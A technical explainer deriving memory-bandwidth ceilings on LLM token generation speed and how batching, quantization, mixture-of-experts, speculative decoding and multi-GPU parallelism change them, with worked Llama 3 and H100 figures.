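# Memory bandwidth as the upper bound on LLM token generation speed

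## Why reading memory sets the speed of a single stream

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip that runs it has to read nearly the whole model from memory. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can move from its main memory to its arithmetic units, therefore puts an upper bound on how fast a model can write for one user. Dividing the bandwidth by the bytes read per token gives this bound in tokens per second. Engineers use it to predict a model's speed before running it, to judge how good a piece of serving software is, and to estimate what a service costs to operate.

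### From prompt to token

A language model generates text in tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set in training and fill a few hundred large matrices. To choose the next token, the chip takes the latest one through every layer of the model, multiplying by one matrix after another, and computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary. This run is called a forward pass. A program then draws a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts another forward pass. Each pass has to wait for the previous one to finish because it takes the newly drawn token as its input.

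All the prompt's tokens exist from the start, so the chip can take them through the layers together, in a phase called prefill. It then generates the output one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Each time the chip fetches a matrix, it applies it to perhaps thousands of tokens in prefill but only one in decode.

Decode also has to read a record of the conversation. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the current token draw on the earlier ones, and for this it needs two vectors per earlier token, a key and a value. Serving software stores these vectors instead of recomputing them each time. The store is the KV cache, and attention reads all of it at every decode step. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size, which for one conversation is:

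KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value × context length

The factor of 2 accounts for both keys and values. KV heads are the parallel units of attention that have their own keys and values, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value vector. The context length is the number of tokens so far, including the prompt.

The example from here on is Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, running on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, the model takes up about 16 GB. The H100 stores it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory beside the processor that delivers up to 3.35 TB per second.

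The chip has to read the same 16 GB of weights from memory for every token because its on-chip storage is too small to hold them. The H100 version that Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) profiled in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* has a 60 MB cache shared by the whole chip, plus 228 KB of fast memory in each of its 132 processing units, which adds another 30 MB. Going by the matrix dimensions they list, a single layer of Llama 3 8B is about 436 MB, and there are 32 layers, so the first layer's weights are overwritten long before the chip reads the last layer.

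### The rule

A decode step has to move bytes and do arithmetic. Good software overlaps the two, so the step takes at least as long as the slower one:

time per step ≥ max(bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth, operations ÷ arithmetic rate)

Computer architects call this the roofline model. Which term dominates depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs per byte it reads. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate it for decode in *RooflineBench*. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the intensity is about 1 operation per byte. For attention in Llama 3 8B, the intensity is higher, at about 4 operations per byte of cache, because four sets of queries share each stored key and value.

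The H100 can do far more arithmetic per byte than decoding needs. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), a programmer's account of the same derivation, puts the chip's 8-bit arithmetic at 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 590 for each byte its memory can deliver. At 16 bits, the ratio halves to about 295 operations per byte. The arithmetic for one decode step of Llama 3 8B then takes about 16 microseconds, while reading from memory takes 4.8 milliseconds. The 16-bit ratio for Nvidia's later B200 is similar, at about 292.

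This assumes a batch size of 1, where each forward pass advances one sequence. If a few hundred users share each read of the weights, the arithmetic takes as long as the read. The batch size at which this happens is called the critical batch size.

Hardware counters measure this idleness directly. Siavashi's group ran four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and recorded how heavily the main matrix operations used the chip's processing units. The operations reached 73 to 97% of peak throughput in prefill without a stored prefix, but only 6.5 to 12.7% in decode with one to eight sequences at a time. Even the decode figure overstates the useful work, because the H100's matrix instruction processes blocks of 64 rows and a single sequence fills only one row.

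With memory as the binding term, the rule for one stream reduces to the bandwidth ceiling, the most forward passes per second that memory allows:

bandwidth ceiling = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per forward pass

For Llama 3 8B on the H100 at short context, dividing 3,350 GB/s by 16 GB gives a maximum of about 209 forward passes per second. Ordinary decoding produces one token per pass, so single-stream speed, the tokens per second that one user sees, is also at most about 209.

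A longer context lowers the ceiling because each step also reads the KV cache. With 32 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per value, each token adds 131 KB to the cache. This has little effect at a couple of thousand tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the cache is about 13 GB, so each step reads 29 GB of weights and cache, and the ceiling falls to about 115 tokens per second. The cache becomes larger than the weights at around 122,000 tokens.

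### What the bound covers

The ceiling limits the number of forward passes per second. Some methods, most notably speculative decoding, can produce more than one token per pass, so a system that uses them can generate more than 209 tokens per second without exceeding this limit.

The formula uses the peak bandwidth from the manufacturer's data sheet, which no real program sustains throughout a forward pass. Measured speeds should therefore always be lower than the calculated speed, and a large shortfall suggests that the software, or sometimes the hardware, is leaving bandwidth unused.

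The formula uses the bandwidth of whichever memory holds the weights. With Llama 3 8B in a desktop computer's main memory, the ceiling is about 4 tokens per second at 67 GB/s, the bandwidth that *LLM inference speed of light* quotes for an AMD Ryzen 7950X. Patel and Singh describe accelerators that hold the weights in on-chip memory, where the same formula gives a much higher ceiling than it does for HBM.

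Using the full model size for "bytes read" also causes a small error in the other direction, because it includes the whole table that turns incoming tokens into vectors, while a decode step reads only one row of it. In Llama 3 8B the table is about 1 GB, and leaving it out raises the short-context ceiling from 209 to about 223 tokens per second. Most published estimates, including most of those below, ignore this.

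### How close real systems come

Careful software can get within about 10% of the limit set by memory bandwidth. *LLM inference speed of light* describes a minimal program written for this purpose, which ran Mistral 7B on an RTX 4090, a consumer card with about 1 TB/s of bandwidth. The program took 15.4 ms per token, compared with a theoretical minimum of 14.1 ms. The widely used llama.cpp took 17.1 ms on the same card.

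On current data-centre chips with standard software the picture is a good deal worse. Josef Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single-stream decode on four Nvidia GPUs in stock PyTorch, the most common software framework for such models. One of the models was Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same dimensions as the example here. At 2,048 tokens of context the results were:

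| GPU | Peak bandwidth | Fastest possible step | Measured step | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 54.4 ms | 69.9 ms | 78% |
| L40S | 864 GB/s | 18.9 ms | 26.5 ms | 71% |
| A100 80 GB | 2,039 GB/s | 8.0 ms | 19.3 ms | 42% |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 4.9 ms | 16.1 ms | 30% |

The H100 generated about 62 tokens per second, against a ceiling of 205. It has eleven times the bandwidth of the L4 but was only a little over four times as fast. The upper bound held in every row, and it was a decent forecast for the slow cards, but it was off by a factor of three for the H100.

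The gap widened at longer contexts. Going from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens adds about half a millisecond to the H100's fastest possible step, but the measured step grew by ten milliseconds. An H100 can read about 33 GB in that time, and the cache had grown by less than 2 GB, so this software was clearly doing much more than reading the cache once. An ordinary installation won't come near the limit of 115 tokens per second calculated above for a 100,000-token context.

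### Where the time goes

A GPU runs a model as a sequence of kernels, small programs that each perform one or a few operations. Chen counts roughly 320 of them in a forward pass of Llama 3.1 8B. The CPU has to launch each kernel, and if one finishes before the next launch is ready, the GPU sits idle. Launches take about the same time on any GPU, while faster memory shortens the kernels, so the fastest chip in the table leaves the largest share of its bandwidth unused.

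Chen tested this explanation with CUDA graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the sequence of kernels once and then replays it without separate launches. On the H100, this cut the step time of the similar-sized Qwen-2.5-7B from 14.8 to 11.8 ms, averaged over ten sessions, a speed-up of 1.26 times. On the L4 the gain was 3%. Chen concludes that launch overhead is the binding constraint on the H100 at short context. That seems too strong, because the graphs removed only 3 ms of the more than 10 ms between the original step time and the fastest possible for this model, about 4.6 ms.

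In other cases launch overhead really does swamp everything else. Ha and Kim (2026), in *Wavefront Decoding*, studied looped language models, which run the same layers several times for each token in order to get the effect of a deeper network from fewer weights. Their two test models, on an RTX A6000 with 768 GB/s, landed at opposite ends of the scale:

| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-3.5B |
|---|---|---|
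| Bytes read per token | 21.5 GB | 107.9 GB |
| Ceiling | 35.7 tokens/s | 7.1 tokens/s |
| Measured | 6.62 tokens/s | 5.29 tokens/s |
| Share of ceiling | 18% | 74% |
| Gain from CUDA graphs | 148% | 3% |

Dividing bandwidth by model size overestimates the speed of Ouro, in the first row, because the model goes through its 48 layers four times per token. The layers don't fit on the chip, so they have to be read from memory each time. Ouro's weights come to only 5.2 GB, and counting them once would give almost 150 tokens per second.

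Layer size accounts for the rest of the table. Ouro applies a layer 192 times per token and reads about 112 MB each time, which takes the A6000 about 0.15 ms. In practice each application took nearly 0.8 ms because PyTorch took longer to launch the layer's kernels than the GPU took to run them, leaving the GPU idle 65% of the time. Huginn's layers are about seven times larger and each takes more than a millisecond to read, so PyTorch can launch the next kernels while the GPU is still running the current ones. CUDA graphs raised Ouro's speed from 6.7 to 16.7 tokens per second, still under half its ceiling.

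The delays that remain after individual kernel launches are removed are harder to eliminate. *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) tackles them in a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Reading its 2.48 GB of weights limits an H100 to about 1,350 forward passes per second. The serving systems vLLM and SGLang, which already use CUDA graphs, achieved at most half of the available bandwidth. Launching an empty kernel still took 1.3 microseconds with graphs, compared with 2.1 without. Each kernel also has to wait for the slowest part of the previous one to finish, and then for its own first data to arrive. The group estimates that 5 microseconds of such stalls per kernel, with 7 kernels per layer and 16 layers, would cut 1,350 passes per second to 770.

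Small matrices can also keep a GPU from reaching its full bandwidth. According to *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip specialized in decode, the H100 reaches full bandwidth only when a kernel processes more than about 1 GB of data. The largest matrix in a layer of Llama 3 8B is 117 MB.

Spector and colleagues addressed this by writing the whole forward pass as one kernel, which can begin loading the next weights while earlier operations are still finishing. It reached 78% of the H100's bandwidth. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) reports the same approach in a complete serving system, for a larger model that reads about 7.1 GB per token at 8,000 tokens of context, which limits its speed to about 470 tokens per second. vLLM reached 185 tokens per second and the single kernel reached 292, or 62% of the limit. Writing such kernels by hand is laborious,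 but *MPK* (2026) describes a compiler that produces them automatically and cuts latency by a factor of up to 1.7.

Even a single kernel can be limited by something other than memory bandwidth. On a B200, where bandwidth caps Llama-3.2-1B at around 3,000 passes per second, Spector's group got a forward pass down to roughly 600 microseconds, or about 1,700 passes per second. Only 30 of those microseconds were spent waiting for weights. The largest share, 250 microseconds, was spent passing intermediate results from one operation to the next. Those results are so small that more bandwidth would do almost nothing to reduce the delay.

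## How batching, quantization, mixture-of-experts and speculative decoding change the figure

The ceiling of 209 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B on an H100 applies when the model serves a single user, has 16-bit weights, uses all of them for every token, and generates one token per forward pass. Commercial services usually change several of these conditions at once, and each change affects a different term of the rule.

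### Batching

With batching, the chip takes the newest token of many conversations through the model in one forward pass and reads each weight once for all of them. Every conversation still has its own KV cache, so for a batch of b users the rule becomes:

time per step ≥ max((weight bytes + b × cache bytes per user) ÷ memory bandwidth, b × operations per token ÷ arithmetic rate)

If contexts are short enough to ignore the cache, the reading time stays the same however many users there are, while the arithmetic grows with each one. Users can join without slowing anyone down until the two times are equal. The model does two operations per weight for each token, so the number of weights cancels out of the comparison. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the resulting critical batch size as:

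b* = bytes per weight × arithmetic rate ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For the H100 at 16 bits, b* is about 295 users. Finn, in *How fast can an LLM go?*, gets the same number for 8-bit weights, because they halve the data to read but the chip also does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. In principle, each of the 295 users could still get 209 tokens per second, for a total of about 62,000. Beyond that, the total stays flat and every new user slows down the others.

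In practice the KV cache gets in the way much earlier. At 8,000 tokens of context, each user of Llama 3 8B adds about 1.05 GB to the bytes read per pass:

| Users | Read per pass | Ceiling per user | Ceiling in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 GB | 196 tokens/s | 196 tokens/s |
| 16 | 32.8 GB | 102 tokens/s | 1,640 tokens/s |
| 32 | 49.6 GB | 68 tokens/s | 2,160 tokens/s |
| 61 | 80.0 GB | 42 tokens/s | 2,560 tokens/s |

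With about 16 or more users, the chip spends more time reading caches than weights. At 61 users the H100's 80 GB of memory is full, and each pass takes 24 ms of reading but only 1 ms of arithmetic. The batch therefore can't reach the critical size of 295 at this context length. More memory capacity wouldn't help much, because reading a 1.05 GB cache for each token at 3,350 GB/s limits total output to about 3,200 tokens per second.

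Batching still greatly benefits the operator, since the chip generates eleven times as many tokens in total for 32 users as for one. It also spreads the launch overhead described above across users, because a pass launches roughly the same kernels for 32 users as for one.

### Why batching doesn't help with long contexts

Users in a batch share the weights, but each conversation has its own cache. Each additional user therefore increases cache reads and attention arithmetic in the same proportion, so the arithmetic intensity of attention doesn't change. For Llama 3 8B it is about 4 operations per byte, while an H100 could do 295. At 100,000 tokens, each cache takes up 13 GB, so only four users fit on an H100. Together they get at most 196 tokens per second, compared with 115 for one user.

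The intensity rises when more of the model's attention heads share each stored key and value. Erdil puts it at 2g ÷ bytes per value, where g is the number of query heads per KV head. In the original design g is 1, and attention over a long context then uses less than 1% of an Nvidia chip's arithmetic capacity. Llama 3 8B uses this sharing, called grouped-query attention, with a g of 4. Sharing also shrinks the cache. For a 4,000-token context, Patel and Singh list 2.1 GB for the older Llama 2 7B, which has no grouping, and 0.54 GB for Llama 3 8B. In the popular open models that Erdil considers, g is between 4 and 12, which still leaves long-context decoding limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size.

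Multi-head latent attention goes further by storing one compressed vector per token in each layer, shared by all the heads, instead of separate keys and values. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, uses this method. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 61 layers and stores 576 numbers per token in each. At 16 bits per number, this comes to 70 KB per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives the same figure, and lists 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. Even the far smaller Llama 3 8B needs 131 KB.

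DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache requires more arithmetic. Each of the 128 heads works on the long compressed vector instead of its own short key, so by Erdil's count attention takes about four times as much computation as in a standard design. Based on the dimensions in the technical report, it performs about 242 operations per byte of cache. The H100 can perform 295 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so reading and arithmetic take nearly the same time and little capacity is idle.

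Another approach is to skip most of the cache. *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (Li and Lee, 2026) describes software that picks out the parts of the cache likely to matter and checks every few steps whether it has missed too much. It read 11.7% of the cache on average and made decode steps up to 6.2 times faster at 128,000 tokens. Across three models of about 7 billion parameters, the average score on a long-context benchmark fell from 41.8 to 40.7. For a single Llama 3 8B conversation of that length, reading so little of the cache would raise the ceiling only about 1.8-fold, because each step still reads all 16 GB of weights. A sixfold gain probably requires a batch, or a baseline that runs well below its own ceiling.

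### Quantization

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits. For decoding, shrinking only the weights is enough, because the chip can read them as 4-bit values and convert them back to 16 bits just before multiplying. Patel and Singh describe two common methods. GPTQ rounds the weights and adjusts for the resulting error, and AWQ protects the small share of weights that affect the output most. Rounding the intermediate results of a pass is harder, because in larger models a few of them are around a hundred times bigger than the rest.

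With 4-bit weights, Llama 3 8B takes up 4 GB, or slightly more in practice because these formats also store scaling factors. The short-context ceiling on the H100 rises fourfold, from 209 to about 840 tokens per second.

Three things cut into this gain:

- **Long contexts.** At 100,000 tokens the chip still reads 13 GB of cache if the cache stays at 16 bits, so the ceiling rises only from 115 to 196 tokens per second, a factor of 1.7. Storing the cache in 8 bits as well would bring it to about 317.
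- **Large batches.** Smaller weights take less time to read, but the 16-bit arithmetic takes as long as before, so the critical batch size falls from 295 to about 74. Between 74 and 295 short-context users, the advantage of 4-bit weights shrinks from fourfold to nothing.
- **Software overhead.** Reading the weights takes less than 5 ms of the 16.1 ms step that Chen measured on the H100. If the rest stayed the same, 4-bit weights would shorten the step to about 12.5 ms, making it only 1.3 times as fast.

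### Mixture-of-experts

In most models, most of the weights are in the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. A mixture-of-experts model splits such a block into many smaller ones, called experts, and a small router network picks a few of them for each token. The weights that one token uses are called the model's active parameters, and at batch size 1 the chip has to read only these.

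Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits per weight, it fits on one H100 and has a short-context ceiling of about 260 tokens per second. A dense model of the same total size, which uses all its weights for every token, would be limited to about 72. The memory still has to hold every expert, because the next token may need different ones.

Different users' tokens also need different experts, and this erodes the saving as the batch grows. Let s be the total number of experts divided by the number active per token. If the router picks evenly and independently, a given token skips a given expert with probability 1 − 1/s, and all b tokens in the batch skip it with probability (1 − 1/s)^b. Erdil concludes that the expected share of experts read in a pass is:

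share read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

With s = 32, the value for DeepSeek-V3, this gives:

| Batch size | Share of experts read | Expert reads per user, compared with one user alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100% |
| 8 | 22% | 90% |
| 32 | 64% | 64% |
| 128 | 98% | 25% |

A dense model would read an eighth as much weight data per user with eight users as with one, but in this mixture-of-experts model, eight users share very little of the weight data they need. Real routers don't choose experts quite independently, so the actual overlap is somewhat higher than in the table.

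Sparsity also raises the critical batch size. At 128 users the chip reads nearly all the experts, but the average expert processes only 4 tokens. Like a dense model, each expert needs about 300 tokens before its arithmetic takes as long as reading its weights.

Reiner Pope, a chip designer who previously worked on Google's AI chips, turns this into a rule of thumb in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026): the batch should exceed about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. He said DeepSeek activates 32 of its 256 experts, which gives a ratio of 8 and a batch size of about 2,400.

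That number of experts is wrong. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 8 active experts out of 256, plus one shared expert that every token uses. The ratio of total to active parameters is about 18 (671 billion to 37 billion), so Pope's formula gives a critical batch size of roughly 5,400. For the routed experts alone, the ratio is 32 and the critical batch size is about 9,600. The overall figure is lower because every token also uses the attention weights, whose critical batch size is around 300.

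The corrected numbers are consistent with DeepSeek's report that, during decoding, each expert usually receives at most 256 tokens at a time and memory access is the bottleneck. With 1 in 32 experts active, 256 tokens per expert corresponds to a batch of about 8,200 sequences. That is more than three times Pope's 2,400, but still just below the point where arithmetic becomes the bottleneck in the experts.

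### Speculative decoding

At small batch sizes, most of the chip's arithmetic capacity is idle, and speculative decoding uses it to check guessed tokens. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) use a small draft model to generate the next few tokens one at a time. The large target model then processes all of these tokens in a single forward pass, much as it would process a prompt. This verification pass reads the target's weights once and produces its probabilities at every drafted position.

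The software then goes through the drafted tokens in order. Say the target model gave a token probability p and the draft model gave it q. If p is at least q, the software accepts the token. Otherwise, it accepts the token with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it throws away the remaining drafts and draws a replacement, choosing each possible token with probability proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts every draft, it draws one extra token from the target's probabilities, which the pass has already computed.

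This procedure leaves the target model's output distribution unchanged, so a poor draft model slows generation but does not make the text worse. Suppose the target model assigns tokens A and B a probability of 50% each, while the draft model proposes A 80% of the time and B 20%. The software accepts A with probability 0.5/0.8, so A is output 50% of the time. It always accepts B, which accounts for 20% of outputs, and it replaces A with B in the 30% of cases where it rejects A. B is therefore also output 50% of the time.

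If the software accepts each token with probability α and the draft is γ tokens long, the expected number of tokens per verification pass is:

tokens per pass = (1 − α^(γ+1)) ÷ (1 − α)

For α = 0.8 and γ = 4, the formula gives 3.4. Erdil's version has α^γ in place of α^(γ+1), which leaves out the extra token after a fully accepted draft and gives 2.95. His measured acceptance rates within the Llama family range from 0.7 to 0.9, so 0.8 is reasonable.

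Speculative decoding also requires reading the draft model's weights. If Llama-3.2-1B, with 2.48 GB of weights, drafts four tokens for Llama 3 8B, the two models together read about 26 GB for every 3.4 tokens generated. That raises the short-context ceiling from 209 to about 430 tokens per second. The large model makes fewer passes per second, but each pass yields more tokens.

Leviathan and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter model on translation and summarization at batch size 1. A 77-million-parameter draft model made it 2.3 to 3.4 times as fast, with the largest speed-up on translation when the larger model always chose its most likely token. In that setting, using an 800-million-parameter draft model instead raised the acceptance rate from 0.75 to 0.82 but cut the speed-up from 3.4 to 1.7 times, because drafting took too long.

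### When drafted tokens stop being cheap

A verification pass with four drafts processes five tokens per user. For Llama 3 8B at short context, the arithmetic takes as long as the memory reads at about 59 users, instead of 295 without drafting. At 295 users, a verification pass takes five times as long as an ordinary pass but produces only 3.4 tokens per user, so drafting makes the service about a third slower even if the drafts take no time to generate.

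*EfficientRollout* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this limit for reinforcement learning, where a model in training writes a large batch of answers and a few very long ones finish last. The system decodes normally while the batch is large, then switches to speculative decoding once enough answers have finished, using a 4-bit copy of the model as the drafter. This cut generation time by up to 24% compared with ordinary decoding on standard serving software. That is far below the two- to threefold gains at batch size 1, but the comparison covers the whole run, including the part where speculation is off.

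Long contexts shift the limit in the other direction. Finn points out in *The economics of speculative decoding* that a verification pass reads each user's cache once for all five tokens, so with grouped-query attention, speculation can help even at large batch sizes. Multi-head latent attention removes most of this benefit because it leaves little arithmetic capacity idle even without speculation. For the later DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Finn calculates that a single drafted token already makes this attention arithmetic-bound on a B200.

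In mixture-of-experts models, drafted tokens can add substantial memory traffic even for a single user, since each one may need experts that the chip would not otherwise have read. By the formula above with s = 32, five tokens need 4.7 times as many expert reads as one token but yield only 3.4 tokens of output. If expert reads took up all the time, speculation would slow generation down.

*Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that speculative decoding with three drafted tokens made Mixtral 39% faster on code but 54% slower on mathematics. Neighbouring tokens shared experts more often than chance would predict, but not enough to prevent the slowdown on mathematics. With seven drafted tokens, random routing implies about 3.5 times the data movement of a single token, and the measured overhead on mathematics was 3 times.

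Speculative decoding speeds up recent mixture-of-experts models more than the byte count suggests. Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026), in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, tested ten models with 8 to 512 experts. Earlier work had predicted that speculation would help most at intermediate batch sizes, where the batch already reads most of the experts. In recent models with many small experts, they found larger speed-ups at low batch sizes. This is partly because successive tokens use some of the same experts. Expert layers also take up a much smaller share of the running time than of the weights, so extra expert reads add less time than their size implies. The main reason for this smaller share is that the expert kernels use the H100's bandwidth better than the attention kernels do.

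Differences in software may explain some of the remaining disagreement between published results. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) separates serving engines by whether their kernels read an expert's weights once for all the tokens that chose it or again for each token. An engine that rereads the weights gains nothing when tokens choose the same expert, unless the weights are still in the chip's cache.

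## Why adding chips raises the speed less than the added bandwidth

Quantization and sparse experts raise the maximum generation speed by cutting the number of bytes a chip has to read. The other way to raise it is to add bandwidth, usually by spreading one model over several chips. Large models need several chips anyway. Llama 3 70B, for example, takes up 140 GB at 16 bits, and an H100 holds 80 GB.

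### Splitting every layer

Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix evenly across the chips, which read their pieces at the same time. With N chips, reading the weights takes 1/N as long, so the ceiling on generation speed is N times as high.

However, no chip ends up with a complete result. In the feed-forward block, for example, each of two chips computes half of the intermediate values and multiplies them by the matching half of the second matrix. Each chip then has only part of the sum for every output, and the other chip has the rest. Before the model can go on, the chips have to add their partial sums and share the totals, an operation called an all-reduce. Attention needs one as well, so even two chips exchange results twice per layer. With many chips, it is better to slice the matrices along both dimensions. Erdil counts four exchanges per layer in that case, one for each matrix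 multiplication that has to wait for the one before.

These exchanges move little data. For one user of Llama 3 70B, the vector that passes between layers is 16 KB, which the links between H100s could carry in about 0.04 microseconds. But starting a transfer and waiting for the other chips takes microseconds, however small the message. More bandwidth doesn't shorten this synchronization delay.

Real systems with as few as two chips generate tokens more slowly than their combined bandwidth allows. In 2022 the programmer Kipply calculated from memory bandwidth that two GPUs would take 8.4 ms per token, but measured 13.5 ms. Exchanging data between the GPUs probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since single GPUs also run slower than their bandwidth allows.

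Pipeline parallelism avoids most of the exchanges between chips by giving each chip a set of consecutive whole layers. But a token must pass through the layers in order, so for a single stream only one chip reads weights at a time. Two H100s that split Llama 3 70B this way need 42 ms per token, the same as one H100 would if the model fit in its memory. The second chip adds memory capacity, and it increases total output if other users' tokens keep the pipeline full.

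Erdil sees little use for pipelines on Nvidia hardware. An H100 takes 24 ms to read its full 80 GB, so a service that runs faster than about 41 tokens per second can't use all that memory. Extra users can go to separate copies of the model, which don't need to communicate.

### The best number of chips

Erdil's simplest model of a tensor-parallel step adds the waiting time to the reading time:

time per step = layers × exchanges per layer × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + weight bytes ÷ (N × memory bandwidth)

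The model assumes short contexts and that a message takes 1 microsecond to hop from one chip to the next. Because the slices run along both dimensions, each exchange involves about √N chips, which the model treats as a ring. Partial sums travel round the ring once and the totals travel round again, making 2 × (√N − 1) hops.

For Llama 3 70B, 26 H100s read their shares of the weights in 1.6 ms, so bandwidth alone would allow about 610 tokens per second. But the chips must also exchange data 320 times per token across the model's 80 layers, which takes another 2.6 ms and lowers the speed to about 234 tokens per second.

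Adding more chips would make it slower still, since reading time shrinks with N while waiting time grows with √N. Let R be the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and K the number of exchanges per step times 1 µs. The step time is then 2K(√N − 1) + R/N. Its derivative, K/√N − R/N², is zero at:

best N = (R ÷ K)^(2/3)

Llama 3 70B has an R of 42 ms and a K of 0.32 ms, which gives 26 chips. At the best N, reading takes K√N and waiting takes 2K(√N − 1), so a large system at its fastest spends nearly two-thirds of each step waiting. The table compares Erdil's maximum speeds with what the same chips' bandwidth would allow on its own:

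| Model (16-bit) | Best number of H100s | Bandwidth alone | With delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 2,300 tokens/s | 966 tokens/s |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 610 tokens/s | 234 tokens/s |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 400 tokens/s | 148 tokens/s |
| PaLM 540B | 79 | 240 tokens/s | 86 tokens/s |

Eleven H100s run Llama 3 8B at less than five times the 209 tokens per second that one H100 could theoretically reach.

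Putting the best N back into the formula gives the shortest possible step:

minimum time per step = 3 × K^(2/3) × R^(1/3) − 2K

Bandwidth affects only R, and the formula for the minimum time uses the cube root of R. For very large models, where the last term hardly matters, doubling every chip's bandwidth cuts the minimum time by only about 20%. For Llama 3 70B, it cuts the time by 24%, from 4.2 to 3.2 ms, and lowers the best number of chips to 16. Halving either the hop time or the number of exchanges instead would cut the minimum time by 35%. Google's PaLM models can halve the number of exchanges because they run attention and the feed-forward block in parallel.

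In dense models, the number of layers grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters. Substituting this into the formula gives the rule of thumb that the minimum time grows with the square root of model size. On a fixed set of chips, bandwidth alone would make a model with 50 times the weights 50 times slower. If each model runs on the number of chips that makes it fastest, the larger one is only about 7 times slower.

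Google's measurements of PaLM fit well with the rule that the minimum time per token grows with the square root of the parameter count. The best times per token for the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 ms. The rule predicts 11 and 33 ms for the two larger versions, based on the time for the smallest.

The evidence from Llama is weaker. In 2024, the fastest provider on Nvidia hardware ran Llama 3 8B at roughly 400 tokens per second. From that speed, Erdil calculates 135 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for one with 405 billion. The fastest provider of Llama 3 70B reached about 150, but the match is partly luck. According to Erdil's more detailed model, that provider could not have reached this speed at its price without speculative decoding, which the simple rule leaves out.

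### How long the chips wait

Assuming one microsecond per hop and no other overhead is optimistic. For the more detailed model, Erdil took timings from the source code of Nvidia's communication library. An exchange takes 6.8 µs to start, plus 1.2 µs for each additional GPU within a server and 10 µs for each doubling of the number of servers. Launching a kernel adds about 4 µs per exchange, the same kind of overhead that Chen found on single GPUs. The model also assumes that chips sustain only 75% of their peak bandwidth.

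With these numbers, Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits runs fastest on 48 H100s, or six servers. Erdil's formulas then give about 3.4 ms of reading and 13 ms of waiting per forward pass, or about 60 passes per second. His published maximum is higher, at 122 tokens per second, because it includes speculative decoding. The H100 has 64% more bandwidth than the older A100, but the maximum speed for Llama 3 70B rises only from 132 to 152 tokens per second, a smaller gain than the cube root might suggest.

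Sankaralingam, in *Serving Intelligence*, a talk from Nvidia on the limits of inference hardware, arrives at far higher speeds using a performance model called Liminal. It covers systems of 8 to 128 chips with HBM and a fast switch between them:

| Model | Active parameters | 8 chips | 128 chips | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 402 billion | 80 tokens/s | 780 tokens/s | 9.8× |
| Llama 3 70B | 68 billion | 381 tokens/s | 2,100 tokens/s | 5.5× |
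| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 billion | 522 tokens/s | 2,400 tokens/s | 4.6× |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 billion | 3,200 tokens/s | 5,000 tokens/s | 1.6× |

The larger system has 16 times the bandwidth in every row. Llama 3 405B requires reading so much data per token that it gets more than half of the speed benefit, while GPT-OSS-120B gets almost none.

Liminal gives 780 tokens per second, while Erdil's formulas allow about 60 passes per second, because Liminal assumes a much shorter delay for each exchange between chips. This delay can be calculated from the table. Eight chips that read 402 GB eighty times per second need about 4 TB/s each. At that rate, 128 chips would read the weights in 0.8 ms. At 780 tokens per second, each token takes about 1.3 ms, which leaves about 0.5 ms for waiting, or 4 µs per layer. The same calculation for Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 gives 4 to 5 µs per layer. With two to four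 exchanges per layer, the delay is 1 to 2 µs per exchange. Erdil's formulas give 26 µs per exchange for the 48 H100s, including kernel launch.

That difference accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. If Liminal's 128 chips waited as long as Erdil's formulas imply for 16 servers, Llama 3 405B would run at fewer than 60 tokens per second despite the extra bandwidth. However, Erdil models H100 servers running Nvidia's standard library, while Sankaralingam models how fast a well-tuned system could run. His chart of speed against delay marks "today" and "feasible" as separate points.

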